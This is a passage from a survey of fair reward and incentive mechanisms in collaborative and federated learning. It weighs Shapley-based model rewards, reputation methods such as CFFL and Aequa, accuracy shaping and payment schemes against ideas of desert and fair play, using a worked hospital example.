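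In the blood-pressure example from the discussion of information gain, a hospital with three patients has 1 bit of information and would have 2 bits with another hospital's 12 patients. Each reading contains noise with a variance of 100. To give the hospital 1.5 bits, the central party adds noise with a variance of 200 to each of the other 12 readings. This raises the noise variance of each to 300, so each is worth a third of an unaltered reading and the 12 together are worth four. The hospital then has the equivalent of seven patients, which gives it half the base-2 logarithm of 8, or 1.5 bits.

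The central party adds no noise to the hospital's own data, because otherwise the hospital could improve its reward by training the model again on its own records. This also means that no amount of noise can push a reward below what the contributor had to begin with. Hospital 2's model can be worth anything from 5 to 8, but the central party could not produce one worth 4.8 by this method. In practice, hospital 2 would keep what it had but get nothing in return for its data.

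Sim and colleagues tested the scheme on artificial data, on records of 442 diabetes patients and on California house prices. They divided the data among three contributors in many different ways, and among ten in one set of tests. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.5 gave the smaller contributors more informative models, which usually made better predictions.

However, the information in a model was only loosely related to how well it predicted. On the diabetes and housing data, about 15% of the models given as rewards predicted worse than the one the contributor could have trained alone. Some smaller contributors also got better predictions than the largest contributor. With ten contributors and ρ at 0.5, most of the weakened models predicted almost as well as the full one, apparently because the task did not need all the data. A hospital that cares about diagnoses would hardly notice such a difference,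 even if the formula had set its reward well below the maximum.

### Measuring contributions as ratios

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, keep the formula with ρ but measure contributions differently. They look at the fraction by which a contributor raises a coalition's value:

relative gain = v(S with i) / v(S) − 1

They average this gain over all the orders in which contributors could join. A gain counts as 0 if the coalition was worth nothing before the contributor joined, so nobody gets credit for joining first.

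Hospital 1 raises the value from 5 to 8 when it joins second, a gain of 60%, and its average relative gain over the two orders is 0.3. Hospital 2 raises the value from 7 to 8 when it joins second, a gain of about 14%, and its average is 0.071. At ρ = 1, hospital 2's model would be worth 1.9, compared with 4.8 under the ordinary Shapley value. The pool would have to lower ρ to about 0.33 to satisfy individual rationality.

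Filter and colleagues motivate the change by comparing a contributor that raises a weak model's accuracy from 10% to 20% with one that raises a strong model's from 90% to 92%. They say the ordinary Shapley value rewards the second more. This is a mistake, because the first adds 10 points and the second adds 2, so it already favours the first by five to one.

The two methods do disagree about which is larger, a rise from 10% to 12% accuracy or a rise from 90% to 95%. The second is larger in percentage points, but the first is larger as a fraction of the starting accuracy (20% compared with about 6%). Among 1,000 patients, the first rise means 20 more correct diagnoses and the second means 50. If desert depends on benefit to others, this example supports using subtraction. The ratios also depend on whether the pool counts successes or mistakes. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the error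 rate, while going from 10% to 12% barely changes it.

The formula also fails in some ordinary cases. If one hospital has scans and the other has the matching diagnoses, each dataset is worthless alone, so every relative gain counts as 0. If two hospitals have identical data, neither improves on the other, so both also get 0. In both cases, the reward formula divides 0 by 0.

Filter and colleagues compared the two methods on seven imaginary contributors with 1 to 7 units of data, setting a coalition's value to the square root of its total data. They report that the ratio method treats the lower-ranked contributors better, but their definitions imply the reverse for the smallest contributor. At ρ = 1, that contributor would receive a model worth about 0.7 under the ratio method and 1.2 under the ordinary Shapley value, compared with 1 for a model it could train alone.

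More usefully, they argue that the ratio method satisfies all four fairness conditions once strict desirability and strict monotonicity are slightly weakened, so these conditions do not single out the Shapley value as Shapley's own axioms do. Sim and colleagues had already noted that other measures could replace it in their formula. A pool therefore needs a further reason to use the Shapley value to set model rewards, such as the argument about diagnoses.

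### Fairness as a correlation

A federated server holds no data to add noise to, so it needs other ways to give some contributors worse models. In *How to Democratise and Protect AI*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with three parties: one with a 90% accurate model, one with an 80% accurate model, and one with no data that uploads random numbers. All three finish with the same shared model. The paper proposes letting contributors rate each other's credibility, but accepts that this may isolate an honest contributor whose data differ greatly from the majority's. That is an odd result if rewards should match contributions, because unusual data can be the most valuable in the pool.

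*Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and Wang, 2020) introduced a method called CFFL and a way to score it. In each round, the server tests every contributor's update on a validation set and adjusts that contributor's reputation. Contributors with better reputations can download more of the combined update. The method is designed to exaggerate differences between contributors. If two contributors have 25% and 15% of the total accuracy, the ratio of their scores for the round is about 1.9 to 1 instead of 1.7 to 1. The server removes anyone whose reputation falls too low.

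They score fairness by comparing the accuracy of the model each contributor could train alone, which stands for its contribution, with the accuracy of the model it finally gets. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one. Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, defend this measure with an example. For contributions of 1, 2 and 10, rewards of 2, 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.91, while rewards of 2, 4 and 20 have a correlation of 1. The second set is exactly proportional, and they consider it fairer.

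But rewards don't have to be proportional to get a perfect score. Suppose three hospitals make contributions of 1, 2 and 3 and get models with accuracies of 90%, 91% and 92%. The contributions and the accuracies both differ from their averages by −1, 0 and 1, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though the third hospital contributed three times as much as the first and got a model only 2 percentage points more accurate. Accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90% would be proportional and much harsher on the smaller contributors, but they would get the same score, because Pearson correlation doesn't change when you add a constant to every reward or multiply every reward by the same positive number.

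The measure is also unreliable when contributors are treated almost equally. If they all get identical models, the correlation is undefined. To score Federated Averaging, Lyu and colleagues had contributors upload and download in turn, which made their models very slightly different. Its scores then ranged from −0.50 to 0.60, but even a score of −0.50 reflects little unfairness if the models are nearly the same. Xu and Lyu found that Federated Averaging could score 0.95 in a test with five contributors, although nothing in it rewards contribution.

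With 20 contributors classifying handwritten digits, CFFL scored about 0.99. The most accurate model any contributor received was right 93.3% of the time, up from the 90.6% that contributor could achieve alone. The best figure under Federated Averaging was 96.3%, so even CFFL's best-rewarded contributor got a worse model than ordinary sharing would have given them. This was true in all six comparisons that Lyu and colleagues report, though some of the gaps were small.

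Xu and Lyu's method, RFFL, avoids this loss and does not need a validation set. The server judges each update by how closely its direction matches that of the combined update, then sends contributors with low reputations only the largest changes. In a test with ten contributors and unequal amounts of digit data, the fairness score was 0.98. The average final accuracy was 95% and the highest was 96%, compared with 92% and 94% under Federated Averaging. Because the average contributor was only about a point behind the best, the method gave almost equal rewards despite its nearly perfect score for rewarding contribution.

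Judging updates by agreement can penalize honest contributors when they are outnumbered. When Xu and Lyu added 11 contributors with deliberately wrong labels to 10 honest ones, the method lowered the honest contributors' reputations and removed them because they disagreed with the majority.

### Narrower copies of one network

*Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025), a recent successor, makes weaker models by cutting down the full one. It trains a neural network that still works when parts of each layer are missing. At every local step, a contributor updates both the full network and a version of random width, down to a quarter of the full width. After training, the largest contributor gets the full network and the others get narrower versions. This works only if nobody can keep the full network during training, so Tastan and colleagues assume that contributors train inside protected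 hardware. They also offer a version without this assumption, which sends out narrower networks from the second round on.

Aequa's full network was the most accurate in 17 of 24 combinations of datasets and ways of dividing them, and Federated Averaging was in the other seven. CGSV, an older reward method, was much less accurate. On small colour photographs divided equally, it reached 61%, compared with 90% for Federated Averaging and 91% for Aequa. Aequa also had the highest correlation between contribution and reward in all 24 combinations. On handwriting from 3,597 people, its correlation was 0.99 and its accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 0.29 and 71.5% for Federated Averaging with some extra local training. Aequa took about 31% longer per round.

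However, Aequa's rule for choosing the models looks less like desert. It favors large average gains over what contributors could achieve alone, with as little variation between those gains as possible. In the ideal case, each contributor gets its standalone accuracy plus the same constant. If three hospitals could reach 50%, 60% and 70% alone and the full model reaches 90%, they get models with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. Tastan and colleagues prove that the correlation is then exactly 1. Yet each hospital gains 20 points from joining, so if the reward for contributing is that gain, all three get the same reward.

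Aequa's other measure of fairness confirms this. It is the spread of the contributors' gains, with a smaller spread counted as fairer, and it comes from *CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025), a method for contributors who train together without a server. Equal gains are a reasonable aim, but if contributors deserve rewards according to what they contribute, those who improved the model more should gain more. Aequa can score well on both measures only because adding the same constant to every value leaves a correlation unchanged.

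The tests in which each contributor had the same number of examples of every kind raise a further doubt. The contributors' standalone accuracies differed mostly by chance, but Aequa's correlations were still between 0.96 and 0.99, so it gave some contributors better models than others mostly because of small chance differences in training. Standalone accuracy also ignores how useful one contributor's data are to the others, which was the objection to paying for standalone value. Tastan and colleagues note that Aequa works with other measures of contribution, including ones based on the Shapley value, so a pool could change the measure and still use narrower networks as rewards.

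*Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025) criticises an earlier method for needing every contributor's standalone results in advance, which may be unrealistic. *CoRe-Fed* (2026) gives contributors more weight in the shared model if their data representations align with it, and adjusts for how often they take part. This rewards them with influence, which benefits a hospital only if it makes the model work better for its own patients.

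### The levelling-down objection

Under Sim and colleagues' formula, hospital 1 gets a model worth 8 whatever ρ is, so raising ρ above 0 only makes hospital 2's model worse. Suppose each point means 10 more correct diagnoses a year. If hospital 2 gets back only what it had, its patients miss out on 30 correct diagnoses a year that the pool could have provided without making hospital 1's model worse. This complaint about desert is similar to one about equality that Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection, which is that equality seems to count in favour of making some people worse off even when nobody becomes better off.

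Sim and colleagues write that lowering ρ requires large contributors to be "altruistic". But altruism normally involves giving something up, and hospital 1 gives up nothing it could have used. Aequa shows how a measure of fairness can encourage levelling down. In tests where a few contributors held most of the data, an older method had a smaller spread of gains than Aequa, because even Aequa's narrowest network was too good for the smallest contributors. When Tastan and colleagues allowed networks as narrow as a tenth of the full width, Aequa beat the other methods in 11 of those 12 tests, partly by giving the smallest contributors worse models.

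The most practical reply is that people contribute more when contributing less gets them a worse model. If hospital 2 gets the full model whatever it supplies, it may supply very little, which makes everyone's model worse. Accuracy shaping applies this idea by setting the accuracy of each contributor's model so that contributing more data is in their interest. Whether this works depends on who would otherwise hold back. If hospital 1 stays the largest contributor, ρ has no effect on its model, so a high ρ gives it no reason to join unless it cares how it compares with hospital 2. A high ρ can still discourage hospital 1 from withholding so much data that it stops being the largest contributor.

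This reply also justifies weakening a model only as much as the incentive requires. If hospital 2 would supply all its data at ρ = 0.1, incentives give no reason to choose 0.5. Once training is over, giving hospital 2 a better copy cannot reduce what it has already supplied. The pool could still refuse, to show future contributors that it keeps to its rules, but hospital 2's patients would bear the harm.

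When contributors compete, giving some of them a weaker copy can help the others, contrary to the objection that it helps nobody. Lyu and colleagues imagine several banks building a model that predicts which small businesses will repay their loans. A large bank may hesitate to join, because sharing what it has learned could help smaller banks take its customers. Xu and Lyu add that researchers running expensive clinical trials may also be competing with one another. In such cases, a large contributor benefits when its rivals receive a worse model, and this might persuade it to take part.

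But this argument is about competition, not desert. A bank that wanted to protect its market share would give the worst model to its closest competitor, even if that competitor had contributed a lot, and a good model to a small bank in another country that had contributed nothing. Hospitals in distant regions don't compete for patients, so the argument gives them no reason to weaken each other's models. Weaker models also harm borrowers, since a bank with a poor model will turn down some businesses that would have repaid.

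A defender of desert could instead argue that fairness depends partly on how people fare relative to one another. On this view, if hospital 1 contributed more, it is unfair for hospital 2 to do equally well, even if hospital 1 would gain nothing from a difference. Grades seem to support this. If a teacher gives everyone an A, the student who wrote the best essay has a complaint, even though her own grade is as high as it could be.

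That complaint is strong partly because other people use grades to see who did well. If everyone has an A, employers can't see that her essay was better. Diagnostic models don't serve that purpose, and the pool can recognise hospital 1's contribution without making hospital 2's copy worse, by publishing the Shapley values or naming hospital 1 first on the research paper. If the pool has licence income, it can also pay hospital 1 more. Levelling down looks necessary only when the model is the sole reward, because hospital 1 already has the best model available and the gap can widen only if hospital 2 gets a worse one.

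A free copy of the model, unlike extra money, does not come out of anyone else's share. So anyone who objects that hospital 2 would get more than it deserves has to hold that a mismatch between reward and contribution is bad in itself. Some people will accept that about a prize, but it is much harder to accept when preventing the mismatch leads to 30 missed diagnoses and the patients had no say in how much data their hospital supplied.

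Weaker copies are even harder to justify when contributors are rewarded repeatedly. In *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023) study contributors who keep collecting data and sharing updates. They found that existing methods of fair reward make the rich get richer, which discourages contributors with fewer resources. In a system like CFFL, a contributor with a weaker model this month may also produce less useful updates next month and lose more reputation. Its earlier reward is then partly responsible for its low contribution, which makes that contribution a poor basis for the next reward. Lin and colleagues first estimate what each contributor adds, then set rewards accordingly while bringing contributors closer to equality over time.

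Sim and colleagues suggest that contributors might agree on a low ρ if they don't know in advance how their contributions will compare. In the hospital example, a hospital that is equally likely to be either of the two would get a model worth 6.4 on average at ρ = 1, and one worth 8 for certain at ρ = 0. If both would supply the same data either way and neither minds the other doing well, they have no reason to choose anything but equal copies.

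## Free-riding and the incentive to contribute

Giving every hospital an equal copy of the model works well if the reward doesn't affect what data each hospital supplies. But collecting, labelling and protecting records costs money, and a hospital that expects the full model whatever it contributes can leave that work to others.

### Why free-riding seems wrong

A desert theorist objects that a hospital that takes the model without contributing anything has done nothing to deserve it. This explains why the contributors owe the hospital nothing, but not why the hospital does wrong by taking the model. We don't call people free-riders for accepting gifts or inheritances they did nothing to deserve.

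The idea of fair play explains the accusation better. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their liberty, those who comply have a right to similar compliance from those who benefit. Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which he limited in *A Theory of Justice* to just arrangements and to people who voluntarily accept the benefits. Suppose ten hospitals agree to label 500 scans each, but one labels none and still downloads the model. On this view, that hospital wrongs the other nine because it benefits from their labeling without doing its share.

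Desert gives the pool a reason to withhold the model from the tenth hospital, but it is fair play that gives the hospital a duty to label its 500 scans. The two principles can also lead to different conclusions about whether anything is wrong. A clinic with no scanner contributes nothing, so it deserves nothing on a contribution view. But if the hospitals invite it to use their model, it breaks no rule and doesn't take unfair advantage of anyone.

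The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people cannot create duties for others just by giving them benefits. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to run it. One resident has enjoyed the broadcasts for months but never agreed to the arrangement. Nozick thought this resident had no duty to give up the assigned day. He added that a principle of fairness should at least require that people gain more from the others' efforts than they lose by doing their own share.

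The example is persuasive partly because the resident can hardly avoid hearing the loudspeakers. A hospital has to ask for the model and install it, so it is much easier to say that the hospital accepted the terms along with the benefit. Nozick's objection is stronger when a pool posts its model online for anyone to download, since a clinic that finds it may never have heard of the pool's rules. His condition about burdens is close to individual rationality, since a hospital would have no duty to label 500 scans if the burden of labeling them exceeded its benefit from the other hospitals' work.

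### When everyone gets the full model

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, worked out how much data self-interested contributors would supply if everyone received the full model. Each contributor chooses how much to collect, and ends up with:

net benefit = a(total data) − c × (own data)

Here a is the accuracy that a model reaches with a given amount of data, and c is what each data point costs the contributor. All the data come from the same source, so one point is as useful as another, and each extra point raises accuracy by less than the one before. The result then follows in four steps:

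1. One more point raises everyone's accuracy by the same amount, whoever collects it.
2. A contributor gains from collecting that point only if the rise in accuracy is worth more than the contributor's own cost.
3. The contributor with the lowest cost therefore goes on collecting after it has stopped being worthwhile for anyone else.
4. It stops at the amount it would have collected alone. By then another point adds too little to repay the others, so they collect nothing.

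This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no contributor could do better by changing only its own contribution. Karimireddy and colleagues call it catastrophic free-riding.

Suppose ten hospitals can each reach an accuracy of 0.95 − 2√(1/m) with m data points, and each point costs the equivalent of 0.0001 in accuracy, or $100 if a perfectly accurate model is worth $1 million to a hospital. The next point raises accuracy by about 1/m^1.5, which falls to 0.0001 when m is 464. A hospital training alone therefore collects 464 points, reaches an accuracy of 0.857 and nets 0.811, or about $811,000. If all ten receive the full model, one hospital still supplies 464 points and nets 0.811, while the other nine supply nothing and net 0.857.

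When costs are equal, the hospitals could also divide the 464 points in other ways. If each supplied about 46, each would net about 0.853. But if one hospital's costs are even slightly lower than the others', it supplies everything. In either case, the ten hospitals together have no more data than one would have alone.

The accusation of unfairness does not fit this outcome very well. The one hospital that supplies data would have collected the same 464 points and netted the same 0.811 if it had been alone. It has given up nothing for the others, so Hart's principle probably gives it no claim against them.

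Free-riding does the most harm by keeping the hospitals from building a better model. If each hospital supplied 215 points, the joint model would reach an accuracy of 0.907 and each hospital would net 0.885 after costs, the best total the ten can achieve. But a hospital that stopped contributing and kept the model would save 0.022 in costs and lose only 0.002 in accuracy.

Karimireddy and colleagues apply the theorem to a law that would make car companies share the data they use to train self-driving cars. Each data point requires somebody to drive a car, so the data are expensive. Each company would collect less because it expected data from the others, and could end up using almost the same amount of data as it did before the law.

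When data is more expensive, free-riding can stop a project from starting at all. A hospital's best net benefit alone is 0.95 − 3c^(1/3), so it collects nothing if the cost per point, c, is above 0.95³/27, or about 0.032. (Karimireddy and colleagues print the general limit as a³/3k, where a is the highest possible accuracy and k is the difficulty of the task, but their formula for net benefit, a − 3(kc)^(1/3), gives a³/27k.) If a point costs about 0.05, with slight differences between hospitals, and the ten hospitals split the cost of 34 points, each would net about 0.44. But when everyone gets the full model, nobody collects anything, because even the hospital with the lowest cost would not start alone.

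How far this applies to real pools depends mostly on what it costs to supply data. A hospital may be able to export an existing archive cheaply, but Karimireddy and colleagues also count privacy risk as a cost, and that risk can rise with the number of records. The theorem also assumes that data are interchangeable. A hospital with the only scans of a rare tumour cannot rely on others to supply them, so it has a reason to contribute even if it will get the full model anyway.

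Contributors may also care about more than their own accuracy and costs. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya call those who follow the rules regardless of their own interest "obedient", and consider them unrealistic. That seems too strong for public hospitals, some of which would probably contribute out of goodwill. But Karimireddy and colleagues note that people become less willing to contribute if they merely believe others are free-riding.

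### Accuracy shaping

The Shapley-based model rewards of Sim and colleagues assume that contributors have already decided what to supply. Karimireddy and colleagues instead treat the amount as a choice, and use accuracy shaping to make a larger contribution worthwhile. When the pool knows each contributor's costs, the rule works as follows:

1. Up to the amount a contributor would collect alone, it gets a model trained only on its own data.
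2. Beyond that amount, each extra point improves its model by slightly more than the point costs.
3. When this would take its accuracy up to that of the full model, it gets the full model, and further data bring no extra reward.

In the example, a hospital that supplies 464 points gets a model with an accuracy of 0.857, and one that supplies 800 gets 0.891. Since every extra point is worth slightly more than it costs, each hospital continues until the pool has no better model to offer. That happens when m, the number of points from each hospital, satisfies:

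0.95 − 2√(1/(10m)) = 0.857 + 0.0001 × (m − 464)

The solution is about 1,211 points each. The pool then has about 26 times as much data as under free-riding, and the full model's accuracy rises to 0.932.

However, 1,211 points cost each hospital 0.121, so each still nets 0.811, the same as it would have netted alone. A scheme can therefore end free-riding without giving the contributors any of the gain. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for accuracy shaping in general, and say that the whole surplus goes to the people who use the model. In terms of the hospitals' own net benefits, free-riding was better, since nine of them netted 0.857 and the tenth netted the same 0.811.

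Patients might still prefer accuracy shaping. The hospitals' net benefits may leave out much of what a correct diagnosis is worth to the patient, and an accuracy of 0.932 is better for patients than 0.857 or even 0.907. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that collecting as much data as possible probably produces the most total benefit in the long run. But if contributors deserve rewards for what they contribute, ten hospitals that raised accuracy by 7 points should keep some of the gain, and accuracy shaping takes as much from them as possible without driving them away.

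The rule also gives different rewards for the same contribution when costs differ. Suppose one hospital's costs are 0.0002 a point, twice those of the others. Alone it would collect only 292 points, so its reward starts to rise sooner, and it rises twice as fast. If this hospital and a lower-cost one each supply 700 points, it gets a model with an accuracy of about 0.915 and the lower-cost one gets 0.881. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that the rule disadvantages lower-cost contributors in both ways, but answer that these contributors still net more, so they have a reason to keep their costs down. That addresses the concern about incentives, but two hospitals that supply equally useful data still receive unequal models. The rule makes more sense if rewards should compensate for cost, because each extra point earns just enough accuracy to cover the hospital's cost of supplying it.

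Every hospital contributes enough data to get the full model, so the pool threatens to hand out worse models but never has to do so. This partly answers the levelling-down objection, because no patient gets a worse diagnosis. But this answer works only if the pool knows what each hospital's data cost.

### When contributors know their costs and the pool does not

Suppose each hospital's cost per data point is either 0.0001 or 0.0002, with equal probability, and only the hospital knows which. If the pool offered high-cost hospitals the full model in return for less data, a low-cost hospital could get the same terms by claiming its cost was high.

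Karimireddy and colleagues show that the pool can collect the most data, on average, by making the smaller deal unattractive to low-cost hospitals. Under their rule, a high-cost hospital supplies 362 points and gets a model with an accuracy of 0.847. If five of the ten hospitals turn out to have low costs, those five supply about 1,164 points each and get the full model, with an accuracy of about 0.927. A low-cost hospital gains nothing by pretending to have high costs. But to deter that pretence, the pool gives the five high-cost hospitals a much worse model than it could give them at no extra cost, even though they did nothing wrong.

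When low-cost contributors are rarer, the pool may do better by requiring less data from them. They then net more than they would alone, only because they could have lied about their costs. Economists call this gain an information rent, and it is hard to argue that contributors deserve it.

A pool with money can use an auction to find out contributors' costs. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which a participant's payment depends on how its participation affects the others and not on its own bid. Suppose a pool needs one archive, and three hospitals could supply equally good ones at costs of $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000. The pool buys from the lowest bidder but pays the second-lowest bid, $30,000. The winner can't raise its payment by exaggerating its costs, and it would lose the sale if it bid more than $30,000. Each hospital therefore does best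 by bidding its true cost, but the payment depends on a rival's costs, which have little to do with what the winner deserves.

### Swapping data one for one

Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, propose a rule for organisations that cannot sell their data, such as hospitals that face legal limits on trading patient records. Each pair of organisations swaps as many data points as the smaller of their two collections contains. If three hospitals collect 100, 50 and 10 points, the first ends up with 100 + 50 + 10 = 160, the second with 50 + 50 + 10 = 110 and the third with 10 + 10 + 10 = 30.

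When ten equal hospitals use this rule, a hospital that matches the others gets nine points from them for each point it collects. It therefore compares the cost of one point with the benefit of ten. In the running example, collecting is worthwhile up to 215 points per hospital, which is the efficient amount, and each hospital nets 0.885. Unlike accuracy shaping, the exchange lets the hospitals keep the gain.

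The hospitals still need to coordinate. It is an equilibrium for all of them to collect the same amount, anywhere from about 46 to 215 points each, because a hospital that collects more than the others gets nothing extra. Hakim and colleagues give a procedure for finding the largest equilibrium. It identifies the party willing to collect the least even if everyone else matches it, fixes that party's amount, and repeats the search among the rest.

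If the parties report their costs and benefits and the organisers enforce the amounts of data assigned from those reports, nobody gains by lying. The organisers can enforce these amounts simply by excluding anyone who contributes less than assigned and giving no credit for contributing more. Without enforcement, a party could understate how much data it was willing to collect, causing the others to be assigned more, and then contribute more than it had promised.

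The exchange is reciprocal, but its rewards are not proportional to contributions. The hospital with 10 points triples its data, while the hospital with 100 gains only 60%. The rule also withholds data that would cost nothing to copy, since the smallest hospital ends up with 30 points when it could have all 160. Hakim and colleagues prove that no other set of collection amounts could make one party better off without making another worse off, but the proof compares only outcomes under the same exchange rule, so it does not rule out giving everyone more data after they have finished collecting.

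### Paying a team from what it produces

Paying contributors in money creates a different difficulty. Suppose ten hospitals collect M units of data in total, at $1,000 per unit, and license the resulting model for 20√M thousand dollars. Their surplus is largest at 100 units, where another unit would cost about as much as it brings in. The hospitals then earn $200,000 and spend $100,000, leaving $100,000.

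If the hospitals share the income equally, each pays the full cost of any extra unit it contributes but gets only a tenth of the income from that unit. They therefore stop at one unit in total, with an income of $20,000 and a surplus of $19,000.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this is a general problem. If a team can observe its total output but not what each member did, and it always shares out everything it earns, no sharing rule makes the efficient amount of work an equilibrium.

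*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) fills in the proof and explains the idea behind it. Suppose all ten members of a team are doing the efficient amount of work, and one secretly does slightly less, saving $1 worth of effort. Because the amount was efficient, the team's output also falls by about $1. To deter the member from cutting back, that member's pay would have to fall by at least $1. But nobody can tell who cut back, so all ten members' pay must fall by at least $1 each, or at least $10 in total. Their pay cannot fall by that much if they always share out all the output, because output has fallen by only about $1.

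A team can solve this by agreeing not to share out all of its income. In Border's version, members get a bonus only if the team reaches a target. The ten hospitals could each get $19,000 if the licence income reaches $200,000, and nothing if it does not. A hospital that supplies its 10 units spends $10,000 and nets $9,000. If it supplied any less, it would lose $19,000 to save at most $10,000. The hospitals might still contribute nothing if none expects the others to contribute, because reaching the target alone would cost one hospital $100,000.

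This scheme is harsh by the standards of desert, because if one hospital falls short, the other nine lose their pay for work they did in full. The hospitals would also be tempted to ignore the rule and share the money anyway, so the threat is more believable if an outsider owns the income. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal, the person or firm that employs the team. It suggests that firms whose owners and workers are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output.

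Holmstrom's theorem applies most directly when the hospitals in a pool can measure how good their model is but cannot tell who supplied what. They have more options if they can measure each hospital's data.

### Why proportional pay can draw too much data

Paying each hospital in proportion to the amount of data it supplies causes the opposite problem, because hospitals then supply too much. Suppose each hospital supplies the efficient 10 units. If one of them adds another unit, the pool's income rises by about $1,000, but that hospital's own pay rises by about $1,900. The other $900 comes from the other hospitals, whose shares have shrunk. Since the unit costs only $1,000, every hospital has a reason to add more, and they do so until they supply 361 units in total.

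Amartya Sen found a way between the two extremes in his 1966 work on cooperatives. If the members are identical, they can share part of the income equally and the rest in proportion to work. In this example a half-and-half split leads to exactly the efficient amount:

| Sharing rule | Units of data | Income | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $19,000 |
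| In proportion to data | 361 | $380,000 | $361,000 | $19,000 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 100 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The weight on proportional pay should equal the percentage by which income rises when the data increase by 1%. If income grows with the square root of the data, it rises by about half a percent, so the weight is one half. If income grew more slowly with data, a smaller part of the pay should be proportional.

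Sen also considered members who care about each other. If each hospital valued a dollar for any other hospital at 50 cents, equal shares would draw about 30 units instead of 1. If each valued the others' dollars as much as its own, equal shares would draw the efficient 100. A network of public hospitals with one budget may come close to this, and would then need proportional pay much less.

Over-contribution is a problem for the view that pay should be proportional to contribution. Under proportional pay, every hospital gets the same $1,053 per unit, and together they waste four-fifths of the possible surplus. One reply is that the amount of data is a poor measure of contribution, because the last unit costs $1,000 and adds only about $530 to the pool's income. Shapley values take diminishing returns into account, and paying by them reduces the problem. The ten hospitals would still supply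 far too much data, about 252 units, but they would keep a surplus of about $65,000.

Sen's mix is also less useful when contributors differ. Bevia and Corchon (2009), in *Cooperative production and efficiency*, derive a sharing rule, different from Sen's, that leads to an efficient result with differing members. They also show that a large class of sharing rules can lead to efficient results only if doubling the data doubles the output. In that case, members gain nothing by working together and would have no reason to form a pool.

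### Data that are worth more to some contributors than to others

Real hospitals have different costs and patients, and they may value accuracy differently. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) extends accuracy shaping to such cases. Its method, RealFM, does not require contributors to share their data, and it lets a model's value rise faster as its accuracy approaches 100%. One formula for this value is 1/(1 − accuracy)² − 1. An improvement from 48% to 49% is then worth about 0.15, while one from 98% to 99% is worth 7,500.

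RealFM rewards contributors with both model accuracy and money. The server keeps a fixed percentage of the value it gets from the model and distributes the rest, but only for data beyond what each contributor would have used alone. Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 records each, but the first would have used 900 on its own and the second 400. The first can be paid for 100 records and the second for 600. This makes sense if the aim is to buy extra data, but a desert theorist would ask why the first hospital's other 900 records earn no money.

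Bornstein and colleagues report that, on real datasets, RealFM increased the benefits to contributors and the server by a factor of more than 1,000, and the amount of data by a factor of more than 10,000. The size of the increase in benefits depends heavily on how the researchers value accuracy, and a formula as steep as the one above can turn a small gain in accuracy into an enormous gain in benefits. RealFM also relies on contributors to tell the server how much data they used, and they could report this falsely.

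In *A Framework for Incentivized Collaborative Learning*, Wang, Khan and colleagues (2023) let some participants pay instead of contributing. A coordinator sets prices and selects who will train the model, and everyone who joined receives it. The price can be low or negative for those who improve the model, moderate for those who only use it, and high for those who make it worse. A clinic with little data could then buy the model it would otherwise have taken for free. If the other members accept the payment, they have little reason to complain on grounds of desert or fair play.

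In *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) examine a mechanism that Murhekar and colleagues proposed in 2025. Every contributor gets the full model, and payments between contributors, which add up to zero, then bring each one's total benefit to its Shapley value. For example, a hospital that gets more from the model than its Shapley value pays the difference, and one that gets less receives the shortfall.

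Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the outcome never maximises total net benefit when contributors share some but not all of their data. At least one contributor supplies more than it would in any efficient outcome. This happens because the Shapley value's average includes small coalitions, where data are scarce and an extra data point is worth more than in the actual pool, so contributors get more credit for that point than it adds to the pool.

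They compare this with externality payments, which adapt an older mechanism for public goods. The pool reimburses each contributor's costs and charges it for all the data it benefits from, at a price equal to what a little more data would be worth to that contributor. These payments also add up to zero, and they lead to the efficient amount. When the ten identical hospitals all supply the same amount, payments of either kind cancel out, but the two mechanisms still draw different amounts of data:

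| Arrangement | Points from each hospital | Accuracy of its model | Net benefit of each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 464 | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| Full model for everyone | 464 from one, none from nine | 0.857 | 0.811 for one, 0.857 for nine |
| Accuracy shaping | 1,211 | 0.932 | 0.811 |
| Shapley payments | 736 | 0.927 | 0.853 |
| One-for-one exchange (largest equilibrium) or externality payments | 215 | 0.907 | 0.885 |

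Shapley payments give the hospitals almost the same total net benefit as free-riding, though they spread it evenly and produce a much better model.

When contributors differ, Shapley payments can leave some worse off than if they had trained alone. For example, the two hospitals' data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 5 and 3. If only hospital 1 uses the model, it gets a model worth 8 and pays 3 to hospital 2, which leaves it with 5. Hospital 1 could have had 7 without joining, so the larger contributor has a good reason to leave even though the payment exactly matches the Shapley measure of contribution. Someone could offer hospital 1 an upfront payment of 2 to stay, but the money would have to come from outside the pool.

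Externality payments avoid this problem as long as nobody's data make another contributor's model worse, but the resulting payoffs don't match contributions. In one of Alkarmi and colleagues' examples, with three contributors whose data are all useful to one another, one contributor gets 39% more than its Shapley value and another gets 20% less. Alkarmi and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off because everyone still does better than alone. Someone who thinks contributors deserve their Shapley values would probably not be satisfied.

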